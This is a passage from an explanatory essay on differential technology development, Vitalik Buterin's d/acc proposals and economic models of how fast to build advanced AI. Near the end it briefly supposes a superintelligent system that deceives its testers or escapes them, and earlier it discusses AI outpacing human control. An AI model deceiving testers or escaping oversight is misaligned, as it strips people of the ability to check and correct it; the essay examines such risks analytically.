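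This approach works only if people can tell which technologies are protective. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, said it would make war impossible. In the 1960s Soviet censors saw no military value in the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on how surfaces reflect radar, so they let him publish it. American engineers then used it to design a stealth bomber. Sandberg thinks danger is easier to predict when it comes from a technology's defining feature, as with the energy of a nuclear bomb, or when the technology improves gradually. He expects prediction to be hardest for general-purpose technologies such as AI.

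An early version of *Differential technology development* adds that the method can still help after a harmful technology has spread widely, as clean energy does now. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink, 2024), renames the idea but keeps the same classes.

### A danger in year 5 and a defence in year 8

Suppose that on present trends a dangerous capability will arrive in year 5 and the defence against it in year 8, so people are exposed for three years. The table shows what happens if all research runs at half speed, if it runs at double speed, or if extra money brings only the defence forward.

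| Policy | Danger arrives | Defence arrives | Years exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Halve all progress | 10 | 16 | 6 |
| Double all progress | 2.5 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Bring only the defence forward three years | 5 | 5 | 0 |

As in the earlier example of the virus and the vaccines, slowing everything down lengthens the exposure and speeding everything up shortens it. An accelerationist could fairly cite this, but it holds only if research alone determines when the defence arrives, and most defences also need clinical trials, factories, trained staff or new laws.

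Suppose the defence will still be ready in year 8 on present trends, but the last r of those years go on work that faster research cannot shorten. The invention itself then comes in year 8 − r. If all research runs at s times its present speed, the number of years exposed is

(3 − r)/s + r

or zero if the result is negative. The next table applies this formula to four values of r.

| Years exposed | r = 0 | r = 3 | r = 5 | r = 8 |
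|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Halve all progress | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Double all progress | 1.5 | 3 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Bring only the invention of the defence forward three years | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The ranking of fast and slow reverses when r passes 3, the length of the original gap. Below that, the defence is delayed mainly by the time it takes to invent, so speed helps. Above it, the defence would be invented before the danger arrives anyway and then held up by institutions, so faster research hastens the danger without hastening the protection much. When r is 8, nothing is left to invent, so extra research money achieves nothing.

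Covid vaccines suggest that r can be large. Moderna designed its vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. American regulators authorised it that December, and it took about another year to fully vaccinate half the world's people. Almost all of the delay came after the invention, even though governments shortened it by paying for factories before they knew whether the vaccines worked.

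Delaying only the dangerous technology by three years would close the gap in every column, because it would then arrive in year 8, the same year as the defence. This is the most reliable policy in the example, but Bostrom considered it the hardest to enforce.

### Buterin's answer to the manifesto

Buterin co-founded Ethereum, a blockchain (a shared database that many computers maintain without a central owner). In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) agrees with Andreessen about the past. Life expectancy rose so much over the last century that even the world wars look like dips on a rising line, and he thinks the harm from a decade's delay is extremely great. He says he writes about exceptions "with a heavy heart".

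He disagrees about direction. New technology often solves problems caused by older technology, but in his examples people deliberately made it do so. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol. Solar power became cheap because concern about the climate led engineers to work on it and governments and companies to fund them. He concludes that people maximising profit will not automatically choose such directions. For example, an air filter in a lecture hall protects the audience and everyone they meet that week, but the hall's owner can charge only the audience.

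Buterin calls his alternative d/acc. The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. He sorts defences by whether they protect physical things or information, then divides each group again.

| Kind of defence | Protects against | His examples |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale physical | War and broken supply chains | Satellite internet, ways of living without long supply chains |
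| Biological | Natural and engineered diseases | Air filters, germ-killing ultraviolet light, wastewater tests, quickly made vaccines |
| Cyber | Attacks where everyone can agree who the attacker is | Secure chips in phones, hardened operating systems, cryptographic proofs |
| Informational | Deception, where people may disagree about who the attacker is | Community Notes, prediction markets, scam warnings |

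A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic tool that lets someone prove a single fact, such as their citizenship, without revealing who they are. Community Notes, a system on the social network X, attaches a correction to a post if users from across the political spectrum approve the correction, so no official has to decide what is true.

He gives the most detail on biology, where he wants protection to work without compulsion. Suppose each person with a new virus infects three others. Cleaner indoor air halves that to 1.5. If 60% of people then take enough care to stop passing the virus on, the number falls to 0.6 and the outbreak dies out. The same care without the clean air would leave it at 1.2, and the outbreak would keep growing. But with a virus as contagious as measles, each case can infect 18 people, and would still infect 3.6 after both measures. Air filters and voluntary precautions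 could therefore stop something like the original Covid, but stopping the worst plague an attacker might design would also require fast detection and vaccines.

### Why decentralisation is part of the test

Buterin rejects putting cameras in every room as a way for governments to pursue defence, because he thinks people govern themselves more freely where defence is easy. Where attack is easy, he expects fighting, then rule by the strongest. His favourite example of easy defence is Switzerland, which gives great power to its regions and to referendums. He attributes the country's survival partly to its mountains.

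Buterin also thinks central authorities can be the source of the danger. His examples in *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) come from Covid, and include the World Health Organization's long delay in acknowledging that the virus spreads through the air and the possibility that government-funded research started the pandemic. A technology therefore passes his test only if it protects people without requiring them to trust whoever is in charge.

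Defensive technology protects bad governments as well as good ones. A dictator with excellent missile defences and unbreakable encryption is harder to remove, so a world that favours defence also favours whoever already holds power. The essay *beyond defensive technology* distinguishes whether a technology upsets or preserves the existing order from whether it helps attack or defence. Buterin's condition that technology should also spread power partly addresses the problem of entrenched governments, because defences that individuals own can protect them from their own government.

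### What he proposes for superintelligent AI

Buterin considers AI different from earlier technologies because it is a new kind of mind that could overtake humans. He fears that even if it spared everyone, people would end up as its pets. He also worries that human rulers could use AI to watch everybody, which old empires could not do, and command robot armies that would never refuse an order.

Buterin considers two common plans and sees problems with both. One would give the development of superintelligence to a single international body. In nine polls, Buterin asked social media users whether they would prefer one group to have advanced AI ten years before everyone else or a ten-year delay for everyone. A majority chose the delay in every poll, and by at least two to one in seven of them. But the scientist Michael Nielsen points out in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023)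 that Buterin's followers tend to be people looking for alternatives to state-run money, so their distrust of central control is unsurprising.

The other plan relies on many competing AIs to keep each other in check. Buterin has tried to maintain that kind of balance in Ethereum, where one program, Prysm, once ran more than 70% of the network. Its share fell below 45%, but only after people in the community worked to reduce it. He thinks self-improving AIs would be harder to balance, because the strongest could pull ahead very quickly and nobody could then restrain it. Nielsen agrees, since information businesses often end with one or a few winners.

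Buterin prefers AI that strengthens people. Companies would make tools now instead of independent agents, then use brain-computer interfaces to connect people and machines more closely, and perhaps eventually merge the two. This would give AI developers something to build, whereas he thinks the safety movement mostly tells them to stop.

His own argument about competition counts against this plan. He writes that civilisations in which humans play a secondary role would outperform those that insist on human control. A person connected to an AI is still much slower than the AI alone, so the same competition would favour removing the person. Faster connections reduce that disadvantage but don't remove it, which may be why he eventually considers whether people could copy their minds onto computers.

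Nielsen raises a different worry, that technology gives its makers power over everyone else even when they publish the code. Few people are able to rewrite an open-source web browser, although anyone may legally do so. People with computers attached to their brains would depend far more on the makers of those computers. Nielsen acknowledges that AI that writes software on request could return some of this power to users, but he thinks that even specifying what one wants takes great skill.

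### Liability and a switch for industrial chips

The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They said his plan would suit a world with 50 years to prepare, but superintelligence might be only six years away, so somebody also had to slow the dangerous work. His 2023 essay offered no specific way to do that, but in January 2025 he proposed two.

He began with reasons to be cautious about regulating AI. Rules written around today's technology go out of date. A Californian bill, SB 1047, would have applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train, but the Chinese company DeepSeek then trained a leading model for about $6 million. Governments also tend to exempt their own armed forces, which he regards as the most likely builders of a catastrophic AI.

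His first choice is therefore legal liability, which does not depend on how anyone builds a model. He would make users pay for the harm they cause with AI, because they decide what it does, and extend some liability to the companies that build it or offer it as a service. More unusually, he suggests also holding the owners of any equipment liable if an AI hacks it in the process of causing a disaster. That would give hospitals, laboratories and power companies a reason to secure their systems.

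Bankruptcy limits a company's liability to what the company is worth, though. Suppose a company could spend $1 million on security to reduce the chance of a $10 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. That would save society an average of $10 million. But if the company is worth only $500 million, it would save itself an average of only $500,000. A rational company would not spend the money unless it had to carry insurance. Nobody could collect damages after a disaster that killed everyone, and armed forces can often ignore lawsuits.

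If liability proved too weak, Buterin would favour creating a way to cut the world's available compute by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Industrial AI hardware would contain a secure chip that needs weekly digital signatures from three international bodies, at least one of them independent of any military. If any of the three refused to sign, all the hardware would stop. Authorising one machine would authorise every machine, so a government could not quietly exempt its army. Laptops and other consumer devices would be unaffected.

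If the compute in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, the rate assumed earlier for the pause letter, a 90% cut in available compute would set AI training back about 20 months, and a 99% cut about 40 months. That could matter a lot in an emergency. But the models already trained would still exist, and better methods would make the remaining chips more productive. When the signatures resumed, all the missing compute would return at once, creating the overhang problem from the pause debate on a larger scale.

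The scheme also gives three institutions the power to stop an industry, which is odd for a programme of decentralisation. Buterin argues that they could not favour anyone. He prefers the scheme to proposals that America win the race and then force limits on China, because it would restrict everyone equally. He calls both liability and the hardware switch stopgaps. He expects a laptop to be able to do anything a supercomputer can do now within about five years, so the extra time is useful only if people use it to build defences.

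### Tools that serve both sides

The obvious difficulty for d/acc is dual use: the same technology can both protect and harm. Nielsen observes that countries with nuclear weapons have often described them as defensive, and that a group can kill people by withholding a vaccine, which does not make vaccines offensive. He finds it clearer to ask whose interest a technology serves, though that is tricky too. Buterin accepts that some cases are unclear but compares defence with freedom, which people also value despite disagreeing about its limits.

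That reply works for his better examples, such as air filters, which nobody has found a good way to use in an attack on a city. It works less well for cyber defence, because a program that finds flaws in software helps attackers as well as defenders. Buterin is wary of military technology for this reason. He told an interviewer in 2024 that someone might start building weapons to help Ukraine and see a completely different war a year later.

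Sometimes developing the protection also depends on having the danger to study, as when safety researchers need newer AI models. If the defence always takes three years of work after the danger arrives, nobody can bring it forward, and the option in the fourth row of the tables above is unavailable. Funders can then only prepare general methods, such as vaccine factories that can switch quickly to a new virus.

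### A balance that moves

The balance between attack and defence can also shift. Stone castles protected their owners for centuries until cannon could break the walls, and engineers then designed lower, thicker fortresses to withstand them. Buterin argues that an advantage for attackers in one area need not be fatal, because stronger defences elsewhere can compensate. This seems true of many wars, but secure computers would not make up for an unstoppable biological virus.

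Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe showed in 2019 that the balance between attack and defense can shift even when both sides have identical tools. Suppose attackers and defenders search separately for 100 hidden flaws in a program, each side has the same chance p of finding any given flaw, and defenders fix what they find. Attackers will then know of 100 × p × (1 − p) unfixed flaws on average.

| Chance of finding each flaw | Flaws that attackers can use |
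|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 1 |

Better tools therefore make things worse at first and then much better. An accelerationist could argue that the world should hurry through the period when things are worse. But if defenders receive the better tools first, they can find 50% of the flaws while attackers still find 10%, which leaves attackers with five usable flaws instead of 25. This head start helps at any overall speed, provided that defenders install their fixes promptly.

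Inventing a defence early doesn't ensure that people adopt it in time. Sandberg's clearest example of putting a defence first is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, which could eventually break most of the codes now protecting private data. America's standards agency began looking for replacements in 2016 and published the first standards in 2024, while quantum computers were still too weak to break the old codes. Yet in December 2026, US security agencies and eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, were still urging everyone to switch quickly, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197*. Attackers can also store encrypted messages now and read them later, so the new encryption is already too late to protect some secrets.

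### Spreading power and spreading danger

Buterin wants to spread both protection and power, but these aims can conflict. If 1,000 people have access to a tool that could cause a catastrophe, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of causing one in a given year, the yearly risk is about 0.1%. If ten million people have it, a catastrophe is nearly certain within the year. *Thinking Out Loud*, a discussion of safety technologies, notes that the tension between safety through concentration and freedom through decentralisation becomes more obvious as the risks grow.

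He does not support spreading every technology, and he criticises people who want decentralised AI without caring whether it favours attack, because they have no answer to constant danger from all sides. He thinks society should make defensive tools common enough that offensive tools matter less. Whether that is possible depends on how dangerous the worst offensive tools are.

Nielsen calls a technology a recipe for ruin if it could threaten civilisation and almost anyone could make it once they knew how. He finds d/acc very sensible if no such recipes exist. If they do, he considers it a good start that leaves out the main problem, because the only workable protection might be for nobody to learn the recipe. Defences can reduce the number of recipes, since a virus that would ruin a world without clean air or rapid vaccines might only injure one that has them. But building defences cannot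 prove that no recipes remain, and d/acc has no method for deciding what people should avoid discovering.

### Who pays for defence

Markets supply too little of what economists call public goods, which benefit people whether or not they pay. Nielsen thinks safety and security are often public goods, and that Buterin relies too heavily on an appeal to values. He asks exactly how the market should change. For example, the makers of Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created. Nielsen thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had earned ten times as much, because more companies would prepare for the next pandemic. In later notes, Nielsen (2024) describes the larger task as aligning a liberal society's institutions, including its markets, with differential technological development.

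Some defences do have paying customers. Office workers may pay for clean air to avoid colds, and households buy solar panels and batteries to save money. Buterin stresses that the same technology can help people both survive and live well. He proposes liability and new ways of funding public goods to support defences that lack paying customers.

The best known of these is quadratic funding, which he helped develop. A sponsor tops up small donations so that a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of what people gave. If 100 people give $1 each, the project receives 100², or $10,000, and the sponsor pays $9,900 of it. If one person gives $100, the project receives only that $100. In practice, sponsors have a fixed budget, so they scale the payments down. The formula favors projects with many donors because broad support is a reasonable sign of a public good.

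Buterin admits it can become a popularity contest, in which background work that everyone relies on gets nothing. It also gives donors no natural way to oppose a harmful project. When he proposed letting donors pay to reduce a project's funding, many people hated the idea. In his newer scheme, deep funding, jurors judge only which of two projects contributed more to a third, and competing AI models extend their judgments to thousands of projects. Both schemes could distribute money better, but they still need someone to supply it.

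### What the money has bought

Buterin supplied some of the money himself. In 2021 the makers of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, sent him a huge number of coins, and he gave many of them to CryptoRelief, a Covid fund for India. The fund returned $100 million to him in 2022 so that he could make grants faster, which he does through an organisation called Balvi. Balvi has paid for air-quality monitors, research on ultraviolet light, cheap tests and vaccines, and it requires the projects it supports to publish their designs. In January 2026 he set aside a further 16,384 ether, then worth about $45 million, for open and verifiable software and hardware.

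Other funders have had larger budgets or used the d/acc name. In 2024 the start-up investor Entrepreneur First opened a programme for defensive companies with $250,000 of investment. Britain's research agency ARIA committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, which aims to prove mathematically that an AI system will stay within set limits. The American defence research agency DARPA ran a contest for AI systems that repair software and awarded the winning team $4 million in August 2025. The finalists' systems found 54 of the 70 flaws the organisers had planted, and fixed 43.

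The DARPA result is the best evidence here that funding can speed up the development of a defence, although planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones. Balvi's projects are harder to judge, because nobody will know how well they work until another pandemic comes. Buterin estimated in 2024 that governments could put several neglected biological defences in place for at most $5 billion. That is a small fraction of the cost of one of the largest AI data centres, but no government has spent that much on the defences he listed.

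### From steering to slowing, 2026

In February 2026 Buterin wrote that both Ethereum and his view of how civilisation should build human-level AI are about "choosing a positive direction rather than embracing undifferentiated acceleration". According to Coinspeaker (2026), he wanted tools that let people use AI models privately on their own machines, cryptographic checks on how models behave, and a system in which AI agents pay one another and put down deposits that they lose if they cheat. These proposals would all influence who controls AI without slowing it down.

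By November he also supported a limit on speed. *Crypto Bubble Check* (Francis, 2026) reported that he backed slowing the race to build data centres. Days earlier, American voters had rejected data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballots, according to The Straits Times' *The great data centre slowdown has begun*. In 2023 arguments for slowing technology had made him very uneasy, and in 2025 he had wanted a way to cut compute only at a critical moment. Slower growth in compute would take effect before any emergency and avoid the sudden return of withheld compute that his hardware switch would cause.

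This is less of a reversal than it sounds, because frontier AI needs far more compute than air filters, vaccine factories or wastewater tests do. Slower growth in compute therefore delays the danger more than it delays those defences. In the arrival example, delaying only the danger was the only policy that worked however long institutions took. Slowing compute growth works less well where the defence itself relies on AI, as in DARPA's contest, because fewer chips would slow the defenders too. A government could reserve some compute for them, but it would have to decide who counts as a defender, and Buterin designed d/acc to avoid giving anyone that decision.

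## Models of how fast to go

Buterin came to support slower growth in compute but did not work out how slow it should be. Philosophers and economists have tried to calculate the best speed by measuring the losses from delay and the danger of haste in the same units. Their answers range from "never" to "as soon as possible", mostly because they make different assumptions about who counts, how risk varies over time, and what else society can change.

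### One percentage point against ten million years

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, began by estimating how many lives would be lost through delay if humanity could eventually settle other stars. He assumed that the local supercluster of galaxies has about 10^13 stars and that each could support 10^10 people. On these assumptions, every second of delay loses more than ten trillion lives that might have been worth living. A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total wellbeing, therefore seems to have an overwhelming reason to hurry.

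Bostrom concluded that reducing extinction risk matters more than speed, because extinction would lose everything. Galaxies last for billions of years. If their resources stay usable for one billion, a year's delay wastes a billionth of the total, while an extra percentage point of extinction risk wastes a hundredth in expectation. A utilitarian should therefore accept a delay of ten million years to reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point.

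The calculation holds only if people in the far future count as much as people today. If we discount future wellbeing by 1% a year, the same percentage point is worth about one year of delay. The calculation also shows only how much delay a gain in safety would justify, not that going slower would make anyone safer.

Bostrom also asked what follows if only people now alive count. Extinction would then take perhaps 40 years of life from each of them. That would be a disaster on the scale of world poverty or disease, but it would no longer outweigh everything else. He thought there was at least a 1% chance that some people now alive could survive long enough to enjoy an enormously better future. They would need advanced technology to arrive before they died, so speed would matter as well as safety.

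About 0.75% of everyone alive dies each year. If a technology would end all those deaths, delaying it for a year breaks even when the delay cuts extinction risk by about 0.75 percentage points. If it would only halve them, the break-even reduction is about half as large. Andreessen's claim that slowing AI leads to deaths fits this calculation, which counts only people alive today. If all future generations count, a reduction of one in a billion is enough to justify the delay.

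### Hurrying through a dangerous period

Aschenbrenner (2020), in *Existential risk and growth*, questioned whether slower growth is safer. He applied the theory of directed technical change to extinction risk and found that the risk could rise and then fall as a society grew richer. People today might be living in a "time of perils", with technology powerful enough to destroy them but not enough wealth to spend heavily on safety.

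Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, rebuilt the argument from a simpler starting point. The yearly chance of catastrophe, δ, depends only on the level of technology, A. If technology advances at speed Ȧ, the total risk X and the chance of survival are

X = ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA, and survival = e^(−X)

Dividing by the speed gives the time people spend at each level of technology. Suppose humanity takes a century to pass through a range of technology levels where the risk of catastrophe is 0.5% a year, and the risk afterwards is negligible. Then X is 0.5 and the chance of survival is 61%. At twice the speed, the passage takes 50 years and the chance of survival is 78%. If progress stopped halfway, the risk would stay at 0.5% a year for ever and catastrophe would eventually be certain.

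This assumes that the danger ends. If later technologies never become safe enough, a burst of speed changes only the date of the disaster. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore added a reason to expect safety, which is that richer people will pay more for it. In their fuller model, society keeps a share x of the consumption it could have and gives up the rest to reduce risk:

δ = constant × A^α × x^β

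If α is 1 and β is 2, doubling technology lets society either halve the risk at the same level of consumption or consume 41% more at the same level of risk. As people grow richer, they value extra consumption less and their own survival more, so they choose more safety. Technology offers these gains only if β is larger than α, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume. If α were 3 and β were 2, doubling technology while holding consumption steady would double the risk.

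They also show how acceleration can be fatal. Suppose protection improves at a rate that doesn't depend on technological growth, so that the danger of any given technology falls with the square of the time elapsed. Humanity then has about a 14% chance of lasting indefinitely if technology grows with the square root of time, but no chance if it grows with time to the power of 1.5. The problem is the same as with the slow laboratory inspections in the first worked example.

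These results concern state risk, which builds up over time. Step risk comes from developing something new. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the yearly step risk proportional to Ȧ^ζ, where Ȧ is the speed of technological development. Doubling the speed then multiplies the total risk from a given set of discoveries by 2^(ζ−1).

| How risk responds to speed | Effect of doubling speed on total risk |
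|---|---|
| ζ = 0, risk comes only from time spent exposed | Halves |
| ζ = 1, each discovery carries its own fixed risk | No change |
| ζ = 2, discoveries are more dangerous when they come close together | Doubles |

An AI that is dangerous from the day its makers switch it on fits the second or third row better than the first. The table leaves out policy changes, which could still make faster growth safer. In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the safest rate of growth is typically positive and may easily be high.

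That is a good argument against stopping technology in general, but not a good one for speeding up AI in particular. In the basic model, acceleration brings every technology forward together, including both cures and hazards. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that promoting vaccines while discouraging pathogen engineering may do more for safety than any change in overall speed.

### How much extinction risk to accept

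*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) starts from the opposite assumption, that AI brings both growth and danger. In its first model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a fixed chance of killing everyone. Society should keep using it until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. For the average American, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a year's consumption is about $40,000, so a year of life is now worth roughly six years of consumption.

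How fast that value rises depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption declines. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, without limit, but if γ is 2, wellbeing has a ceiling. On Jones's scale, the average American is now at 6 and the ceiling is 7, so even infinite consumption would raise wellbeing by only a sixth.

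How long society should use the AI depends heavily on γ. With an extinction risk of 1% a year and γ at 1, society should use it for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. With γ at 2, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. If the risk is 2% a year, society should not start using it at either value of γ.

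Jones then considered a single decision to adopt AI or not, and allowed for medical progress. His result is easy to recompute. With γ at 2, the value of society's future is proportional to

W = 7/(d + m) − 1/(d + m + g)

Here m is the death rate, g is the growth rate of consumption, and d is the discount rate minus the birth rate, which Jones sets at 1%. Without AI, m is 1% and g is 2%, so W = 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 350 − 25 = 325. If AI raises g to 10% and changes nothing else, W = 350 − 8.3 = 341.7. The gamble is worth taking if (1 − risk) × 341.7 exceeds 325, which is true when the risk is below 4.9%.

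| What AI brings if it goes well | W | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year | 341.7 | 4.9% |
| Infinite wealth at once | 350.0 | 7.1% |
| Growth of 10% and half the death rate | 458.0 | 29.0% |

If the true risk of extinction is 10%, society should refuse the AI even if it would bring infinite wealth, but accept it if it would also halve the death rate. There is a limit to how much wealth can improve people's lives, but that limit doesn't apply to extra years of life because they are the same kind of good as the years that extinction would take away.

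If ordinary medicine, or a narrow AI with no power to kill everyone, would have halved the death rate anyway, the value of a future without the dangerous AI rises to 438.1, the highest acceptable risk falls to 4.3%, and society should again refuse the gamble. The strongest reason to gamble therefore holds only if the dangerous technology is the only way to get the cure, which is a question about the direction of technology.

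In this model, even someone who cares a great deal about the future may accept a high risk. With very little discounting and the prospect of infinite wealth, the acceptable risk is 3.1% if AI does nothing for health and 91% if it halves the death rate. Bostrom argued in 2003 that concern for future generations favours extreme caution. Jones reaches a different conclusion because he compares using AI with never using it. Never using it would deny longer lives to every later generation, while a delay would deny them only to the people who die before it ends.

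Jones acknowledges that waiting for the risk to fall may be better than either choice. Houlden (2024) added that option in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*. After correcting an error in his code in 2025, he found that a pause was best for some of the values he had tested.

### Forecasts in place of guesses

Jones describes the risk figures in his first model as "completely made up". Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, also from 2023, instead takes its risk estimates from a forecasting tournament among subject experts and "superforecasters", who have a strong record of predicting other events. Clancy weighs the gains in income and health from science against the engineered pandemics it might make possible.

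Clancy found that science is well worth its risks if the end of civilisation is set aside. Once he included that risk, the answer depended on how much a person values the long-run future and which forecasters they believe. The tournament's superforecasters put the chance of an engineered pathogen wiping out humanity by 2100 at about 0.01%, while the experts put it at about 1%. Reporting this hundredfold disagreement is better than inventing a single number because it shows how little anyone knows, but the range is far too wide to settle a policy.

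### Learning before adopting

Society may be able to find out more by waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, modelled an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that grows faster. The new one may turn out to be harmful, and some sectors that have adopted it will then be unable to go back. If the two technologies suit a sector equally well, it should switch when

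Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (D − 1) × Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

The left side is the extra output from switching now, where Q_N and Q_O are the qualities of the new and old technologies. On the right, μ is the probability that the new technology is harmful, λ is the yearly chance that a harmful technology is found to be harmful, and η is the chance that a sector is stuck with it. The brackets contain the loss to a stuck sector, where D is the damage as a multiple of output, ρ is the discount rate, and g_N and g_O are the growth rates of the new and old technologies.

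In the paper's example, the probability of harm, μ, starts at 20%, λ is 5%, η is one half, and D runs from 1 in the safest sector to 5 in the most dangerous. Each year without a disaster lowers μ slightly, to about 8% after 20 years and about 3% after 40.

| Growth of the new technology | First sector should adopt after | Last sector should adopt after |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6% a year | About 18 years | About 40 years |
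| 3.8% a year | About 9 years | Almost 60 years |

A technology that improves faster should start spreading sooner but take longer to reach every sector. Its damage grows with its abilities. At a discount rate of 4%, permanent harm that grows by 3.8% a year adds up to 500 times its first-year size, compared with 71 times for harm that grows by 2.6%. Society also loses relatively little by waiting when most of the benefits lie far ahead. Where the damage is smaller than the benefit, faster improvement is instead a reason to adopt sooner.

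Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same rate whether or not anybody uses the technology. This assumption favours waiting. If harms appear only in use, a government that keeps a technology out of every sector learns nothing about them, and would do better to try the technology in a few places where mistakes are reversible.

### When to launch superintelligence

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) briefly treated the case in which only people now alive count, and his *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) works through it. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. People have about 40 years left on average, but they could expect about 1,400 if superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it at once would then lengthen the average life as long as the chance that it kills everyone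 is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

Society can also wait while researchers make the system safer. Let p be the risk from launching today, r the rate at which safety work reduces it, m the present death rate and m₁ the death rate after a successful launch. The best time to launch is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m + r)/(m − m₁)]

In Bostrom's model, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (m − m₁)/(m + r). If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, that means waiting eight months and launching at a risk of 18.6%.

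That answer depends heavily on the death rate. Bostrom sets m at 2.5% a year (one in 40) because people would live another 40 years on average at that constant rate. But that rate implies about 200 million deaths in the first year. The real number is less than a third of that, because most people die in old age. With the present rate of 0.75%, the same formula gives a wait of about 11 years. The true wait would be slightly shorter, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age.

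The formula also works if future generations count. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the danger of launching AGI against other threats to humanity's survival. The table does the same, first with an illustrative risk of 0.1% a year from those threats, and then with none, in which case each year of delay loses only a billionth of the future.

| What a year of waiting costs | Risk at launch | Wait |
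|---|---|---|
| 2.5% of living people die | 18.6% | 8 months |
| 0.75% of living people die | 6.0% | 11 years |
| 0.1% chance that another danger ends humanity | 0.9% | 29 years |
| One billionth of humanity's future | About 1 in 100 million | 160 years |

Even someone who fully accepts the argument of *Astronomical Waste* would wait 160 years here, not ten million, because by then there is almost no risk left to remove. Every row assumes that safety work keeps cutting the risk by a tenth each year. If that work stalls, waiting has no benefit. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the longest waits come when safety progress is neither very slow nor very fast. With a starting risk of 50%, the best wait is zero if the risk falls by 1% a year, 9.4 years if it falls by 10%, and 1.7 years if it falls by 90%.

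Bostrom expects safety work to speed up once researchers have a finished system to study. He therefore suggests moving quickly until such a system exists and then pausing for months or a few years before releasing it widely, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one of his examples, the risk starts at 20% and falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, then 25% for the next year, then 5%, which makes the best pause 1.3 years. The advice to hurry depends on that early burst of progress, for which there is no direct evidence. It also depends on people being able to study the system safely, and a system able to deceive its testers or escape from them would be dangerous during the pause.

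People would not agree on a date even if they shared all of Bostrom's estimates. His formula implies that an 80-year-old with a 6% chance of dying each year should accept the 20% risk today, while a healthy 20-year-old should want to wait many years. Bostrom adds that a government that gives extra weight to the sick and the poor should launch earlier, because those people have less to lose and less time to wait.

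Bostrom also notes that the risk can stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, the simple rule would allow someone to kill nearly 97% of people so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Almost everybody would reject that bargain, which suggests totals of life-years leave out something important, such as whether the people at risk agreed to it. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, treats Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerationism and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom, however, says his models do not support any particular policy, partly because they leave out future generations.

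### Choosing more than a speed

The models disagree partly because each lets society change something that another holds fixed.

| Model | What society chooses | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2003 | Whether to put speed or safety first | The size of the future at stake |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | Overall speed and, in the fuller version, spending on safety | The order in which technologies arrive |
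| Jones | Whether to use AI, or for how long | The danger of using it |
| Clancy | How much science to do | The mix of safe and dangerous discoveries |
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Which sectors adopt, and when | How fast the technology improves and people learn |
| Bostrom, 2026 | When to launch | How fast safety work reduces the risk |

Most of these models vary only the speed of development, and the conflict between haste and safety looks less severe if the pace of safety progress can vary too. Suppose extra money for safety research makes the risk in Bostrom's formula fall by 20% a year instead of 10%. At the present death rate, the best wait drops from about 11 years to less than nine, and the risk at launch drops from 6% to about 3%. People get the benefits sooner and more safely, which changing the launch date alone could not achieve.

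Setting the pace by sector helps in a similar way. Acemoglu and Lensman show that when other people bear part of the harm, companies adopt a technology too early, and sometimes in the wrong order across sectors. For example, a social media platform might profit from AI that floods it with disinformation, and so adopt early in a sector that ought to wait. A uniform tax on the technology slows adoption everywhere but doesn't change the order. A separate tax for each sector can correct the order, though officials would need to know the harms in detail. A cruder policy is to leave low-risk sectors free and keep the technology out of the most dangerous ones until the evidence is better. In their model, some version of this policy is always better than doing nothing. They compare it to the European Union's stricter rules for high-risk uses of AI.

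### Guesses, governments and rivals

These results depend on probabilities that nobody has measured. In the version of Jones's first model with γ at 1, raising the yearly risk from 1% to 2% changes the best policy from 40 years of AI to none, and no available evidence distinguishes between those two risks. Precise answers such as "1.3 years" therefore deserve little weight. The models are more useful for identifying bad arguments. They show that a small risk of extinction does not automatically justify a permanent ban if only living people count, and that large benefits do not justify haste if a short wait would keep most of them.

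The models also leave out politics. In most of them, a single planner chooses the best policy and everybody follows it. Bostrom lists many ways in which a real pause could go wrong. Governments might exempt their armed forces, research might move to less careful countries, or officials might build a system of control that outlasts its purpose. A pause might also never end, because people would have the same reason to delay at each new launch date. These dangers are serious, but hurried development has political failures too, which he does not list at the same length.

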